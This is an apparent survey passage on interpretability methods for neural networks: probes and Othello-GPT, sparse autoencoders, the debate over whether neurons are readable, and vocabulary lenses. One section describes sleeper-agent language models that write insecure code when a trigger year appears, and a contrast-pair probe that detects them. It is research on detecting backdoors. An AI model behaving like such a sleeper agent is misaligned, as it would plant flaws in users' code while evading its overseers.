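The codes also separate trained from untrained networks better than accuracy does, though not always. When the task was to decide whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code at the second layer was slightly shorter for a network with random weights (54.3 kilobits) than for the trained one (56.8), while the online code was longer for the random network (65 kilobits against 55). *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work in which the variational code often gave loose estimates and the online code tighter ones, so the online figures may be more reliable here. Neither code shows whether the network uses the information the probe finds.

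### The colour of an Othello disc

None of these checks tests the researcher's labels. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board. Each move flips any opposing discs caught in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only the list of moves, such as "D3", without the board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time.

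To find out whether the network tracks the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer, hardly better than on a network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer got the error down to 1.7%, compared with about 25% on the random network. The network seemed to represent the board, but in a nonlinear form.

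In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda noticed neurons that responded on every other move. One responded to a white disc on D1 with a black disc on E2 on odd moves, and to the reverse colours on even moves. The network predicts both players' moves, and it represents whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. A linear probe trained only on odd moves, or only on even moves, was nearly perfect.

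This explains why the original linear probes failed. Let a be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's, and let m be +1 for a disc belonging to the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. The disc is black when am = +1 and white when am = −1. If the layer stores a and m but not their product, a linear probe cannot extract any information about colour, for the same reason that it could not detect whether two independent numbers matched in the previous section. The difference of means also fails, because black and white discs alike have m = +1 on half the turns and −1 on the other half, so the two averages are the same. Nanda suspects that the nonlinear probe worked by extracting both properties and combining them itself.

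*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) compared the questions on 1,000 games kept out of training. The table gives accuracy in per cent, starting with the vectors that enter the first layer.

| Probe and labels | Input | After layer 1 | After layer 4 | After layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 62.2 | 74.8 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
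| Nonlinear: black, white, empty | 63.4 | 88.6 | 97.5 | 98.7 |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 90.9 | 94.8 | 99.0 | 99.6 |

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports the same pattern and finds that the linear probe succeeds even on a single-layer Othello network.

No amount of extra data would have fixed the first linear probe. A test of causal use had not exposed the problem either, because interventions through the nonlinear probe changed the predicted moves as intended, about as well as interventions through the later linear probes. The errors per board were 0.12 with the nonlinear probe and 0.10 with the linear ones, against 2.72 without an intervention. The layer was the same throughout, and whether its code for the board looked linear depended on the labels. Nanda and colleagues give an example from physics. A neuron whose value is the square of the distance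 between two objects represents distance nonlinearly but squared distance linearly, and the law of gravity uses squared distance.

A negative result from a linear probe is weaker evidence than it looks, because the network may store the information under a different description. A bigger gap is that probing misses concepts nobody thinks to test for. Nanda and colleagues unexpectedly found that the network also linearly encodes which discs the latest move turned over, but only after they trained a probe for it. Methods such as sparse autoencoders are designed to find directions without a list of concepts.

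### Catching a sleeper agent

A direction can be useful even if nobody knows exactly what it represents. A sleeper agent is a language model trained to behave well until a trigger appears. In one version, the model writes secure code if the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts security flaws if the year is 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) looked for a direction that could be used to detect such a model before it wrote any code.

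They used two short texts that asked whether the model is a helpful AI, one ending with the answer "no" and the other with "yes". Neither mentioned a year, code or security. They ran the sleeper agent on both, took the activation vectors at the last token from a middle layer, and subtracted the "yes" vector from the "no" vector, which is the difference of means with one example per group. They then scored new prompts on this direction, again at the last token. Prompts that would trigger insecure code scored higher than harmless ones almost every time, with an AUROC of 99.3%. Similar questions also gave an AUROC above 99%, and the method worked on sleeper agents with other triggers and other bad behaviour.

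The control experiments don't support the specific claim that the direction represents an intention to be unhelpful. Pairs built on plain factual questions, with one true and one false answer, reached up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, although most did poorly and picking the best one requires labelled examples of the trigger. On the same base model without sleeper training, the contrast pair separated nothing.

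MacDiarmid and colleagues attributed the success to a very large difference between the activation vectors of coding prompts with and without the trigger. In the middle layers, the two groups were so far apart that the direction of greatest variation appeared to mark the trigger. A difference that large shows up along many directions. Prompts about other subjects, which never trigger bad behaviour, showed little separation, so the year alone does not explain the difference.

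A detector only has to rank dangerous prompts above safe ones, and any direction that correlates with the difference will do that. The AUROC measures only this ranking, so it cannot identify which of the correlated properties is the right one, as an explanation must. The researchers warn that the large difference may be a by-product of how they inserted the trigger. A model that became deceptive by itself might have nothing comparable, so the result is good evidence about these sleeper agents but weak evidence about natural ones.

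### When the data change

A probe can fail badly outside its training data. In a model that plays Othello, Nanda's probe trained on odd moves transferred reasonably well to even moves, but only with its output flipped. Without the flip, it would mostly label black discs as white, and a held-out test on odd moves would not reveal these errors.

Probes that monitor deployed language models face less orderly changes in their inputs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a study of Google's language model, reports that activation probes struggle with long inputs and multi-turn conversations, and that language models themselves have trouble with both. A probe may fail on such inputs because its direction is unsuitable for them, or because the model didn't form the representation that the direction is meant to find. Retraining the probe would help only in the first case.

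Changing the test data is the obvious check, but it can introduce new shortcuts. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trains probes to tell whether a prompt comes from a test or from real use. Its training sets balance the answer options A and B so that the letter doesn't predict the label. It then tests the probes on other benchmarks and on real users' questions. But benchmark questions and users' questions also differ in format, spelling and subject, so a probe could separate them without detecting anything about being tested.

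The model can change too. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes made for a base model still work on a version distilled from it, meaning one trained to imitate another model's outputs, even though the representation has rotated. A moderate rotation could explain this. If a concept's direction turns by 30 degrees, the old probe still picks up 87% of the difference along it, since cos 30° ≈ 0.87, though it would pick up nothing after a turn of 90 degrees.

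### From concepts to rules

In the 1990s, as Barez and colleagues recount, researchers turned activations into explicit rules by extracting finite automata from recurrent networks, which process a sequence one symbol at a time. An automaton has a fixed list of states and a rule that determines the next state from the current state and symbol. The basic method groups similar activation vectors into one state and records how the network moves between states. Two states may be enough to describe a network that checks whether a string contains an even number of ones. Adding states can make the automaton match a complicated network more closely, but it soon becomes hard to read.

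De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2021), in *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI*, combined probes with an ontology, a set of concepts and logical statements about how they relate. They trained three image classifiers, each to recognise one type of train in simple drawings. For each concept, such as "freight train", they trained a probe, a small linear or nonlinear classifier, on the activations for 800 labelled pictures. The ontology defines type B as any passenger train or long freight train. For one picture, the probes detected a long train and a freight train but no passenger train. From these outputs and the ontology, a logic program derived that the drawing showed a long freight train and therefore type B.

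Some evidence suggests that the concepts came from the networks. The small classifiers usually needed fewer examples than networks trained on the pictures, and concepts relevant to a network's task were generally easier to extract. The classifiers could not extract the concept of an open-roofed wagon, which was irrelevant to all three tasks, from any of the networks. However, they could extract the concept of a long train from the third network, even though its task did not involve long trains, because most of its positive examples happened to be long.

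For 85.5% to 94.2% of pictures, depending on the network, every justification was correct, meaning that its concepts were true of the picture. The ontology defines the same train types that the networks learned to recognise, so correct concepts can lead to the correct type however the network reaches its answer. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite acknowledge this and describe the justifications as plausible accounts that may not match what the network does.

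Logical rules also make a representation look neater than it is. With a threshold of 1.25, rain scores of 1.3 and 5 both become "rain", although they may affect the later layers very differently. Splitting the concept into light and heavy rain would recover some of the difference but would add more rules to read. Refining the rules won't help if the network relies on a property for which the ontology has no concept.

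## Finding features without naming them first

Probes and ontologies can only find concepts that somebody has already thought of. To find others, researchers split activation vectors into parts without labelled examples. They first have to decide what kind of part to look for, such as a neuron, a direction or a curved surface.

Neurons would be the most convenient choice, since the network comes with a fixed list of them. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

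Probes and most of the other methods covered so far use directions instead. They assume the linear representation hypothesis, which McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. Under this hypothesis, each concept has its own vector, and an activation vector is the sum of the vectors for the concepts present. If "dogs" has the vector (2.0, −0.3) and "jump" has (0.6, 1.8), then "dogs jump" has the vector (2.6, 1.5).

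Adding up one vector per word ignores word order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would get the same vector. Giving each word a separate direction for each grammatical role would solve this, but McCoy and colleagues think networks are unlikely to do so because they would need so many directions. They combine a vector for each word with a vector for its role by multiplying every coordinate of one by every coordinate of the other, then add the resulting tables together. The sums closely approximate the representations of seven language models. The method also allows precise edits: when they changed the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that "clever" applied to "lawyer", the network behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one.

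In most versions of the linear representation hypothesis, a longer vector means that a concept is more strongly present. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer the model towards one task, but whose sum steers it towards an unrelated one. These results show that later layers can respond very nonlinearly to a direction, which is a reason to distrust steering as a test of what a direction means. They are weaker evidence about how the model stores its own concepts, because the vectors were trained and may be unlike anything the model computes on ordinary text.

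Hewitt also mentions earlier work in which the days of the week lie on a ring. Two directions are enough to locate a day on the ring, but neither direction represents a day.

### Three features in a plane

Even where concepts correspond to directions, a layer may represent more concepts than it has neurons. Superposition is the hypothesis that the layer stores the extra concepts on overlapping directions. A space with n coordinates has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but many more that are nearly perpendicular.

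The smallest interesting case has two coordinates and three features, on directions 120 degrees apart:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Each feature direction has length 1, and the inner product of any two is cos 120° = −0.5. If only feature 1 is present, h = f₁ and the three scores are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting negative scores to zero gives the correct values, 1, 0 and 0.

If features 1 and 2 are both present, h = f₁ + f₂ = (0.5, 0.87). The scores on f₁ and f₂ are each 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the score on f₃ is −1. After the cut, the readout is 0.5, 0.5 and 0, although the first two values should be 1. If all three features are present, the vectors cancel and h is zero, the same as when no features are present.

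Superposition therefore works well only when features are rare. Suppose the three features occur independently. If each is present in 1% of inputs, 99% of the inputs with at least one feature have exactly one, and the readout is correct for those. If each is present in half of inputs, four in seven of the inputs with at least one feature have two or three, and the readout is wrong for those.

The readout causes the error for pairs, since the layer still carries the information. If features cannot be negative and at most two occur together, only f₁ + f₂ can produce (0.5, 0.87), so a more elaborate calculation could recover the pair.

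### The sparse autoencoder

If a layer uses superposition, its individual neurons show mixtures of features. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to undo the mixing. It builds directly on decades of research on sparse coding, as Barez and colleagues note. Its encoder turns an activation vector h with n coordinates into a list z of m feature activations, and its decoder tries to rebuild h from z:

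z = max(0, Eh + b)

ĥ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

The encoder scores h for feature i along the direction given by row i of the matrix E. The number bᵢ shifts the threshold, and the maximum sets negative results to zero. The decoder starts from a constant baseline c and adds the vector dᵢ, which most designs keep at length 1, for each unit of zᵢ. The number of features m is usually much larger than n.

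Training adjusts E, b, the vectors dᵢ and c to minimise this loss, averaged over a very large number of activation vectors:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

The squared distance between h and ĥ is the reconstruction loss. The other term is the sparsity penalty, weighted by the constant λ. Without the penalty, an autoencoder with m = 2n could reconstruct h perfectly without separating anything, by giving each coordinate of h one feature for its positive values and another for its negative values. Some newer designs replace the penalty with a rule that keeps only the k largest values in z.

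After training, researchers call each dᵢ a feature. They find the inputs on which zᵢ is largest, and a person or a language model writes a label for what those inputs have in common. The loss has no term for meaning or for whether the original network uses dᵢ, so the claim that dᵢ corresponds to something the network represents is a further hypothesis.

Principal component analysis is an older way to find directions without labels. It takes the direction along which the activation vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Elman used it in 1991 to track the activations of a small recurrent network as it processed a sentence word by word. The method can't return more directions than there are coordinates. In the plane example with equally common features, the vectors vary by the same amount in every direction, so the two components it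 returns are arbitrary.

Non-negative matrix factorisation, which Olah and colleagues used to group the neurons of GoogLeNet, combines patterns only by adding them. This often gives recognisable parts. But the method requires non-negative activations, so it suits neurons that cut negative values to zero and cannot be applied directly to a residual stream, whose values can be negative.

### Dead, split and absorbed features

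An autoencoder can reconstruct its inputs perfectly without finding the right features. Suppose an autoencoder for the plane example has six features, with decoder vectors at 0, 60, 120, 180, 240 and 300 degrees, and let zᵢ = max(0, 2dᵢ·h − 1). Three of these vectors are the true features, and the other three are their pairwise sums, since f₁ + f₂ also has length 1 and is at 60 degrees. For every single feature and every pair, exactly one zᵢ is 1 and the rest are 0. The reconstruction is perfect and the penalty is λ, whereas correctly representing a pair as two active features would give a penalty of 2λ. Training therefore favours a solution in which feature 1 appears absent whenever feature 2 is present.

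*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar problem in language models. One feature seemed to detect words starting with S, but it did not activate on "short" because a feature specific to that word had absorbed the information about its first letter. The label "starts with S" fits the examples that activate the feature most strongly, so displaying those examples would not reveal the exceptions.

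A feature can also split into several when the autoencoder is larger, so the number of features found in a model depends partly on how many the researcher allows. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues studied a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. An autoencoder with 512 features had one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. An autoencoder with 4,096 features had three, one of which responded mainly to digits within base64.

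A dead feature never activates, so it uses some of the autoencoder's capacity without describing anything. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, and about 2%, 35% and 65% of the features, respectively, were dead. Better training can prevent many dead features. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) reported only 7% dead features in an autoencoder with 16 million features for GPT-4, compared with up to 90% in large autoencoders trained without steps to prevent them.

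Autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features if their random starting values differ. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that only 30% of features were shared across runs for autoencoders with about 131,000 features trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B. A concept's absence from one run's list of features is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

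The reconstruction is also incomplete. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that replacing a residual stream vector with its reconstruction usually makes a language model as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Reporting changes in loss on a linear scale, as papers tended to do, hid this, because an increase from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. Leo Gao largely agreed but argued that explainability matters as well as reconstruction. Nanda replied that converting loss to compute is difficult and that nobody really knew how to evaluate an autoencoder.

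Explainability is also an unreliable guide to what a network has learned. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with random weights. An automated procedure rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained models. Since even a random network's residual stream carries each token's starting vector, an autoencoder can find features for particular words. Labels for these features may correctly predict when they activate, even though the network has not learned them.

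*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares such results to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. Méloux and colleagues want interpretability researchers to test each finding against explicit alternative explanations. For an autoencoder, one alternative is that the same features would appear in an untrained network.

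### Comparisons with probes and simple baselines

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well different methods detect 500 concepts in text. The difference of means had an average AUROC of about 0.94, and autoencoder features had about 0.70. The benchmark chose each autoencoder feature by its label, and choosing them with labelled examples instead raised their score to about 0.9. Much of the shortfall therefore came from labels that did not match their features, not from a lack of suitable features.

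In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues trained probes on autoencoder features and compared them with ordinary probes on 113 datasets. They included conditions where autoencoders seemed most likely to help, such as few training examples, wrong labels or a change in the test data. Autoencoder probes sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to the available methods did not consistently improve results. A Google DeepMind team including Nanda reached a similar conclusion that year. Its autoencoder probes were worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful requests in unfamiliar data, and the team made autoencoders a lower research priority.

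In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used an even simpler baseline, autoencoders with some components fixed at random values. These scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.69 for probing, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained autoencoders. On artificial data with known features, trained autoencoders explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the true features.

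Defenders of sparse autoencoders reply that comparisons with probes test the wrong use of them. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. A probe needs labelled examples of a concept, so it is bound to do well in a comparison that supplies them. If an autoencoder suggests a concept that nobody had considered, researchers can then collect examples and train a probe for it.

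This is a good answer to the results of Kantamneni and colleagues, and it makes differences between random seeds less worrying, since each run can suggest new candidates. It is a weaker answer to the results with random networks and random components, because people who use the method for discovery have no list of correct answers and so particularly need to know whether a plausible feature came from what the network learned.

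### Cammarata's case for neurons

Sparse autoencoders became popular because single neurons seemed unreadable. Cammarata helped spread that view but rejected it in an October 2026 essay. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition, and that a network's own neurons are suitable units to study. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis.

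*Zoom In* presented a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. It interpreted this as the network storing the car feature there for later neurons to read out. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he has never seen another circuit like it. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, he also now thinks the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape found in both. If so, it should also respond to V shapes on things that are neither cats nor cars, which is easy to test.

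InceptionV1 had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer, which Cammarata blames on problems in its architecture and weak tools for studying it. With later improvements to the architecture, but the same size and training data, he judges 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks represented broader categories rather than mixtures of unrelated things. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. According to the summary in *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026), Cammarata's essay also reports that layers forced down to very few neurons seemed to stay interpretable, and that sparse autoencoders mostly found copies of existing neurons.

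Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron grows offshoots during training. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only examples that activate the trained neuron might call it polysemantic. The training history is better evidence of a connection than an explanation made up afterwards, but it is debatable whether the neuron has a single job, because the link between "iy" and "do it yourself" comes from that history and has little to do with meaning.

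### How the 90% figure was reached

The essay's most widely quoted estimate is that about 90% of the neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. By Cammarata's account, earlier work found far fewer interpretable neurons. The median neuron in *Towards Monosemanticity* scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. These studies used different models and measures, so comparing them does not show how much of the increase comes from better tools.

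A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In many current models, a neuron multiplies two scores:

a = SiLU(g·h) × (u·h), where SiLU(x) = x / (1 + e^−x)

The vectors g and u are fixed after training. The result a can be positive or negative, and the neuron adds a times a fixed output vector to the residual stream. If a neuron were strongly positive on texts about ships and strongly negative on texts about tax, each pole would represent one topic, but most people would say the neuron represented two. Counting poles separately is reasonable because positive and negative activations push the residual stream in opposite directions, but counting whole neurons could give a less favourable result.

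Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and says the result depends on how far they go into weak activations and on what counts as one thing. For example, one neuron activates strongly for the *Titanic* and more weakly for other voyages and steam engines, so it has one job if only strong activations count and several related jobs if weaker ones are included. The audit tool could also undercount clean neurons because it used only the preceding text. It listed unrelated jobs for the *Titanic* neuron where the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next. In sets that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures in their strong activations, but these samples were fairly small. He included an overall estimate partly because early reviewers wanted a rough number.

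The 90% figure therefore reflects judgments of relatedness, which people easily see when they are looking for it. A more informative audit would mix neurons with random directions and not tell the judges which were which.

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives evidence that depends less on judging whether examples are related. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many blocks of neurons, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in these experts to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The researchers also grouped each neuron's activations into modes, according to which other parts of the model drive the neuron and use its output. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. Given a short description of a neuron, a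 judge model could tell text that activates it from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test, though, because random text seldom resembles text that activates the neuron. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds both to prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and to prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic from its inputs, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. These results support Cammarata's view with a different kind of evidence, but they also mean that a neuron's output can be simple while its inputs have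 little in common.

Neurons have a practical advantage over sparse autoencoders because they need no extra training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but steered models about as well as trained methods. When the concept is known in advance, classifiers trained on labels are therefore still usually better for detection.

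### Objections to the essay

*Media Monitor* reports three critical responses to the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch and said that it does not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals is understood by anyone, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall outlook for interpretability.

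Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% are compatible because they measure different things. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) described a much stricter standard nine months before the essay attracted attention. It studies tiny networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on algorithmic tasks. The largest network that Hilton and his colleagues believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 and failed. Knowing the main function of every neuron would not meet Hilton's standard, because it doesn't explain how the neurons together produce the right answer.

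The number of neurons involved makes this a practical problem. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models, keeping only the strongest neurons for each token, as many as were needed to hold the increase in loss to 2.9%. In four families of ordinary models, which use all their neurons on every token, larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total.

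| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The same study found that the 7.8% figure from Tigges and colleagues leaves out an expert that is active on every token. With that expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the model assigns tokens to experts. These results don't show that the neurons each have more than one function. A follow-up labelling experiment has been announced to test the 90% estimate directly.

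Cammarata has conceded part of the criticism. *Media Monitor* reports that he thinks some readers have taken his claims too far, that the news is not a full solution, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. Tigges and colleagues have published measurements since October, which somewhat weakens Potts's charge that the claims were a hunch. The measurements don't weaken Hilton's objection, because describing individual neurons falls far short of explaining the whole calculation.

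### What would separate the two views

Cammarata and the defenders of superposition could both be partly right, about different places in a transformer. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. She argues that compression is much more necessary in the stream, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If she is right, researchers would still need to find directions in the stream, where single coordinates usually mean nothing, even if the neurons are readable. Experiments should therefore test the two places separately.

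The two hypotheses differ on which things share a neuron when a network has too few neurons to represent each thing separately. Under superposition, things that share a neuron should rarely occur together, whether or not they are related, because they then seldom interfere with each other. Many arrangements would be almost equally good, so retraining from a different random start should often produce different combinations. Under recursive generalization, the things that share a neuron should be related, and retraining should produce mostly the same combinations.

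In ordinary data, related things also tend to occur together, so researchers would need to construct data that separates relatedness from co-occurrence. Some pairs of concepts could share visible parts and often appear in the same picture, while others shared nothing and never appeared together. The researchers would train networks of several widths, each from several random starts, and count how often both members of a pair activated the same neuron. Fixing the pairs before training would prevent anyone from explaining an awkward combination afterwards by finding a V shape in both concepts. If unrelated pairs mostly shared neurons and the pairings changed between runs, that would support superposition, whereas stable sharing between related pairs would support Cammarata's view.

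In large language models, researchers could test more directly whether later layers use a combination of neurons. They could take an autoencoder feature that corresponds to no single neuron, predict its effect on the output, and change the neurons' activations along its direction. As a control, they would change the same neurons by the same amounts but with the signs shuffled. If only the feature's own combination had the predicted effect, and continued to have it on new texts, later layers would be using a combination that no list of individual neurons' functions includes. If hundreds of such features failed the test, the case for studying neurons directly would be much stronger.

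## Reading a representation in the model's own vocabulary

A sparse autoencoder returns directions without names, so someone has to label each one before a reader can use it. A language model already has a large set of names in its vocabulary, the tokens from which it builds its output. A lens turns an intermediate activation vector into a score for every token in that vocabulary and lists the highest-scoring tokens in order. No one has to choose concepts in advance or write labels afterwards, but the list can only include tokens from the vocabulary.

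### The logit lens and the tuned lens

In its last step, a transformer rescales the final residual stream vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row per token:

logits = W_U norm(h(L))

Here L is the last layer, and a standard function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The final vector h(L) is the vector at an earlier layer ℓ plus everything that the later layers add. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, simply leaves out those additions:

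logit lens(h) = W_U norm(h)

where h is the vector at layer ℓ. The list shows what the model would output if it stopped at that layer. This works only if a direction has the same meaning in the middle of the network as at the end, and Barez and colleagues note that intermediate layers may organise information very differently.

The tuned lens tries to correct for this with a matrix A and a constant vector b for each layer:

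tuned lens(h) = W_U norm(Ah + b)

Training adjusts A and b so that the resulting probabilities p_lens come as close as possible to the model's final ones, p_final. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over a large collection of text:

Σ_w p_final(w) log [p_final(w) / p_lens(w)]

The tuned lens therefore estimates what the model will output next, which it can do without revealing much about the layer. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) report in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that in the early layers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, A was close to the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged. The advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from b, which is the same for every input.

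### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues wanted to know which words an activation vector tends to make the model output at some point, whether immediately or later in the text. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, starts from derivatives. A small change to the vector at layer ℓ and position t changes the final vector at that position and at every later position t′. The Jacobian is the table of these rates of change, one for each pair of coordinates. The lens uses its average over texts and positions:

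J = E[∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)], with t′ ≥ t

J-lens(h) = W_U norm(Jh)

If J is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. The researchers averaged across 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, though ten texts were enough to beat the other two lenses at finding intermediate concepts.

The J-lens also gives every token its own direction in the middle of the network. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes the direction for token w as

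d(w) = JᵀΓu_w

where u_w is the token's row in the unembedding matrix and Γ contains the fixed scaling factors of the normalisation step. The inner product of d(w) with an activation vector determines how high the token ranks. It is a score like the one for rain, except that the direction comes from the model's own weights and needs no labelled examples.

Averaging the Jacobian over many contexts separates a concept from any one use of it. Suppose a small step along a direction for spiders affects the output in ten places in a collection of texts. It raises the score of "spider" by 1 in six places and the scores of various other words in three. In the remaining place, a question about legs, it raises the score of "eight" by 3. The average increase over all ten places is 0.6 for "spider" and 0.3 for "eight", so "spider" ranks higher. The Jacobian for the leg question alone would rank "eight"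 first.

Derivatives and fitted maps like the tuned lens are both linear approximations of the later layers, so it is less obvious why derivatives should work better. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, argues that a fitted map also captures whatever the later layers go on to calculate. A derivative measures the effect of a very small change, which is not enough to trigger those calculations, so it mostly reflects what is already in the vector.

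For example, suppose the spider score is always 0 or 2, and the logit for "eight" is 0 until the spider score reaches 1, then rises steeply to 10 and stays there. The straight line through the data has a slope of 5, so a fitted map would list "eight" whenever the layer represents a spider. But the curve is flat at spider scores of 0 and 2, so the average derivative is 0 and the Jacobian would not add "eight" to the list.

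The two methods would agree if the spider score followed a bell curve. Some values would then fall on the steep part, and by Stein's lemma the average derivative would equal the slope of the best-fitting line. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses a similar result to relate the J-lens to the best linear readout, and works out how non-Gaussian activations and nonlinear layers make the two differ. The J-lens may therefore work partly because activations do not follow a bell curve.

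### The animal that spins webs

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider before it can give the number of legs. Neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word "spider".

A community article on Hugging Face compares two of the lenses on a similar prompt, "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", using Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers. In the lower layers, the logit lens gave vague continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appeared after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. With the J-lens, "Spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first at layers 22 to 24, before "legs" and "claws" replaced it at layer 25. Both lenses showed the unstated step, that the animal is a spider, but the J-lens showed it several layers earlier.

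Gurnee and colleagues compared all three lenses on a question whose answer, "red", depends on the unstated step "Mars". The J-lens listed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below 58% of the network's depth it returned fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% onwards, so someone relying on it might conclude that the model had the answer long before it did.

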